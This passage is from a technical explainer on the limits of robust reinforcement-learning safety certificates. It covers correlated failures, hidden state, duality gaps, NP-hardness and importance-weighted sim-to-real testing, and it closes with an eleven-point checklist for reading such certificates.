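Now suppose a common cause shifts either all the stages or none, and each stage still has a 1 percent chance of shifting. Coverage falls from 99.9 to 99 percent, so exceeding the budget becomes ten times as likely. When independent shifts exceed the budget, they usually do so by one stage, which lowers the probability of success from 0.75 to 0.72, whereas the common cause lowers it to 0.36.

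If the chance of a shift is 10 percent, the formula gives a budget of six at 95 percent confidence, but that budget covers only 90 percent of cases when the shifts have a common cause. Counting how often each stage shifts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the frequency is the same whether the shifts are independent or have a common cause. The average success rate wouldn't reveal it either, since at a 1 percent chance of shifting it is 0.811 with independent shifts and 0.813 with the common cause.

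### What an expected return leaves out

Even with full coverage, the certificate applies only to R(π, P*). Grand-Clément stresses that a run's return, the discounted sum of its rewards, is random, and R is its mean. A policy that earns 100 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and loses 10,000 in the other has a mean of 89.9, the same as a policy that earns 89.9 every time. If returns always lie between 0 and 100, a guaranteed mean of 90 still allows a return of zero in one run out of ten.

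Discounting can also hide disasters. With γ = 0.9, an accident at step 100 counts less than 0.00003 times as much as the same accident at the start. To certify the probability of avoiding accidents, a planner can drop discounting and give a reward of 1 to each run without an accident and 0 to the others, so that the mean reward is that probability.

The bound also covers only what the reward function measures. If a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and no penalty for hitting people, a high bound certifies many deliveries but places no limit on injuries. Adding more kernels to the set doesn't correct this.

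The theorem also assumes that the policy acts on the true state. Suppose the certified policy brakes whenever a person is in the aisle, but the camera misses 2 percent of people. The robot then follows a different policy from the certified one. If the misses are independent, the robot has an 18 percent chance of missing at least one person in ten encounters. A shared cause such as poor lighting can make it miss several in a row.

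A hidden state is a harder problem. If the transition probabilities depend on something the model omits, such as the battery's charge, no single kernel describes the system, so there is no true kernel for U to contain.

A rectangular bound still holds with a hidden variable if the uncertainty set is convex and sa-rectangular, and the transition probabilities stay within the set allowed for each state-action pair whatever the hidden value is. The hidden variable can then do no more harm than a time-varying adversary that sees the state and action, which the rectangular worst case already covers. The guarantee from a linked set with one fixed parameter can fail if the hidden variable changes along the way. On the two-bridge route, for example, wind that turns between the bridges can push the chance of success below the linked guarantee.

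### Fleets that fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical robots, each with a 1 percent chance of breaking down during a shift, and its repair crew can handle 20 breakdowns per shift. If the robots break down independently, the expected number of breakdowns is ten, and more than 20 occur in fewer than 0.2 percent of shifts. If the robots only break down all together, for example because of a faulty software update, the expected number is still ten, but all 1,000 break down in 1 percent of shifts.

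A bound on each robot's expected return can't tell these cases apart, because expectations add up in the same way whether or not the failures are correlated. The variance does differ. For n robots with failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 robots, a correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to 22. With this correlation, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to fleet size, so adding robots doesn't average out the variation.

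A wrong kernel also affects the whole fleet. If 1,000 robots do the 20-stage job, about 818 succeed under the nominal model and about 358 if a common cause has shifted every stage, with little variation around either figure. The certificate based on a budget of two guaranteed 753 on average. If the robots all rely on the same uncertainty set and share one true kernel, the bound holds for all of them or for none, so a 95 percent confidence level does not mean that it holds for 950 of them.

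Certificates based on sampled environments also need care when systems share an environment. In the drone example, Schnitzer and colleagues certified that at most 2.7 percent of environments would push the success probability below 0.71. If 100 drones each flew in independently drawn wind each day, and the risk were at that limit, at least one would meet such conditions on 93.5 percent of days. If all 100 flew in the same wind, they would all meet such conditions together on up to ten days a year, and none would on the other days.

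Shared wind also reduces the number of independent tests. If an operator tests 30 drones on each of ten days, and all 30 face the same wind each day, the 300 tests sample only ten environments. At 99 percent confidence, the simple test for a fixed policy then bounds the risk at 37 percent, instead of the 1.5 percent that 300 independent tests would give.

### Separate worst cases for reward and safety

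Many safety problems have a reward to maximize and costs to keep below fixed limits. In a robust constrained MDP, the planner maximizes the worst-case reward and requires the worst-case value of each cost to stay within its limit. Each worst case is taken separately over the whole uncertainty set, so the worst reward and the worst value of each cost may come from different kernels.

Suppose a robot delivers on time with probability g and hits a shelf with probability g/10, where g depends on the floor's grip and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The worst-case delivery rate is 0.2, and the worst-case collision rate is 0.08. Both bounds hold, but no single value of g produces both rates. If a delivery is worth 1 and a collision is worth −10, the net value is zero for every g, whereas combining the two worst cases gives −0.6. Minimizing the net value over g certifies zero instead of −0.6, but it doesn't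 certify that the collision rate stays within its limit.

The separate worst cases also affect the algorithms. For ordinary constrained MDPs, a common approach replaces the constraint with a penalty and adjusts the penalty's size. This relies on strong duality, meaning the best penalty yields the same optimal value as the original constrained problem. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, show that strong duality can fail in the robust case.

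Their counterexample has two states, and one can work through a version of it by hand. A robot earns rewards in s₀ but also has to spend time at an inspection station, s₁, from which it always returns to s₀. In s₀ it can stay or try to reach the station, and the attempt fails with an unknown probability p between 0 and 0.8. The robot starts in s₀, γ = 0.5, and x is the probability that it tries. Measured as shares of discounted time, the worst cases are

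1/(1 + 0.5x) for time in s₀ and 0.1x/(1 + 0.1x) for time in s₁.

The reward is worst at p = 0, and the inspection time is worst at p = 0.8. Suppose the robot must spend at least 1/22 of its time at the station. The best stationary policy uses x ≈ 0.48 and guarantees a reward share of 0.808. The penalty calculation gives 0.833, which overstates what a stationary policy can guarantee. The robot could achieve 0.833 if it instead tossed a coin before the run to choose x = 0 or x = 1 and kept that choice throughout.

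Ma and colleagues note that earlier work proved strong duality for a different class of policies, and that penalty methods may still work when there is a duality gap. Their own algorithm works directly on the constrained problem, without penalties.

Deciding whether any policy meets all the limits can be NP-hard, even if the transitions are sa-rectangular. Kitamura and colleagues prove this with the same kind of logical formula used to show that regret is hard to compute, in which at least one of the three conditions in each clause must hold.

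- The adversary chooses which clause the process visits first. This is the only uncertainty.
- At the clause, the policy picks one of its three conditions and moves to the state for that variable, where it plays "true" or "false" forever.
- Each clause has its own cost function, which charges less if the policy's choice satisfies the condition it picked.

For each of these costs, the worst kernel sends the process to the matching clause. The policy must therefore perform well under a different kernel for each constraint, using the same set of true-or-false choices. It can meet every limit only if those choices satisfy the formula. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 8.18, and if no assignment satisfies the formula, every policy has at least one worst-case cost of 8.55 or more. This difference stays the same as the formula grows, so the problem is hard even if the costs only need to be computed to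 moderate precision.

Checking whether a given policy is safe is much easier than finding a safe one. With sa-rectangular transitions, dynamic programming can compute the worst case of each cost separately. A planner can therefore verify that a policy it has found is safe, but a solver's failure to find a safe policy doesn't prove that none exists.

This hardness result does not contradict the convergence guarantee of Ma and colleagues. Their best rate requires a small uncertainty set, whereas the adversary in the reduction can send the process to any clause with certainty.

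### What papers on safe reinforcement learning assume

Several papers guarantee safety relative to a user-supplied set. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) gives guarantees on worst-case reward improvement and constraint violation at each training iteration, but only for kernels in that set. Ma and colleagues likewise assume that the robust values can be computed, which in practice usually requires a rectangular set.

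Other methods use a collection of complete models. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a policy to satisfy its constraints on every model in a finite sample. Each model is internally consistent, so it preserves the links between states, but the sample must also represent the real dynamics. A related method, SPiDR, penalizes the policy for visiting states where the predictions of randomized simulators differ. Simulators that share an error can all make the same wrong prediction, so if they all omit the same knee linkage, the penalty doesn't reflect the omission.

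A safety guarantee also applies only to the environment its theorem covers. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, constraint violation during training stays below a limit that depends on estimation bias and sampling error. More simulated runs reduce the sampling error but not the bias. In experiments, the policies also transferred to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone without further training, but the theorem doesn't cover the gap between simulator and robot.

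Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid this gap by testing each new policy on data from the real system. They point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy someone wants to deploy. Their method, Dejavu, records runs of a policy already known to be safe and reweights them to estimate what the new policy would cost. The weight at each step is the product, over the actions so far, of

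probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy.

Dejavu deploys a candidate policy only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the limit. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the method needs no transition model. A simulator error can produce a bad candidate, but it can't make the test more likely to accept an unsafe one.

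The test works best when the two policies are similar. If the new policy makes every recorded action 10 percent more likely, the weight is about 6.7 after 20 steps and 13,800 after 100. The theorem assumes a known maximum weight, and Dejavu cuts off anything above it. If real weights exceed the maximum, the estimated cost is too low, and the new policy looks safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess suggest checking the average weight after the cutoff, since an average below 1 shows that the cutoff reduced some weights.

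Dejavu also limits the total risk over an unlimited series of updates. The simplest version splits a total error probability across the tests. If the total is 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the third 0.42 percent, and all later tests share the rest. The full method needs less data because it passes a successful test's share on to later tests.

Unlike the coverage theorem, this guarantee holds only if developers choose the candidate without using the data that will test it. It also requires that the real environment not change. If the floor gets wet after the recordings, the old data no longer describe the environment, and a policy that passed the test may be unsafe.

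| Source | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mannor and colleagues | the number of deviations stays within a budget, with high probability | states or stages deviate independently |
| *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* | limits on worst-case constraint violation during training | the assumed set contains the true kernel |
| Ma and colleagues | a nearly optimal policy that approximately meets every worst-case constraint | the set contains the true kernel, robust values are computable |
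| Vignola and colleagues | safety throughout learning, with high probability | regularity conditions on the problem |
| *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* | limited constraint violation during training, with high probability | runs come from the training environment, and estimation bias is small |
| Tangri and Calliess | with high probability, no deployed policy exceeds the limit on expected cost | a safe first policy, bounded costs and weights, a fixed real environment |

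In several of these papers, including those by Ma and colleagues and by Tangri and Calliess, a policy is "safe" if its expected cost stays within a limit. If an accident has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.1, and costs are not discounted, a policy that has an accident in one out of ten runs still counts as safe.

### A checklist for reading a certificate

1. List the most plausible common causes, such as a worn part, a delay or a wet floor. Shift every state that each one affects by the full amount, and check that the resulting kernel is still in the set.
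2. Find out where the data came from. If they came from a simulator, ask what the allowance for the simulator's own bias is based on.
3. Look for independence assumptions behind the confidence level. They may concern states, stages, recorded runs or test environments.
4. If someone shrank the set to get a better number, ask for the certificate from the full rectangular set too, and for the evidence that rules out the kernels in between.
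5. Check whether the number is a proven lower bound or only the lowest return that a search found.
6. Check whether the kernel may change during a run. A bound for one fixed parameter doesn't cover a parameter that drifts.
7. Identify what the theorem covers: this particular policy or the procedure that trained it, and the real system or the simulator.
8. Read the definition of the certified quantity. It may be a mean return, a mean cost or the probability of an accident, with or without discounting.
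9. Compare the state in the model with what the sensors actually measure.
10. If there are safety limits, recompute the worst case of each cost for the final policy.
11. Count how many systems will share the same kernel or the same chance events, and work out the loss if all of them fall short on the same day.
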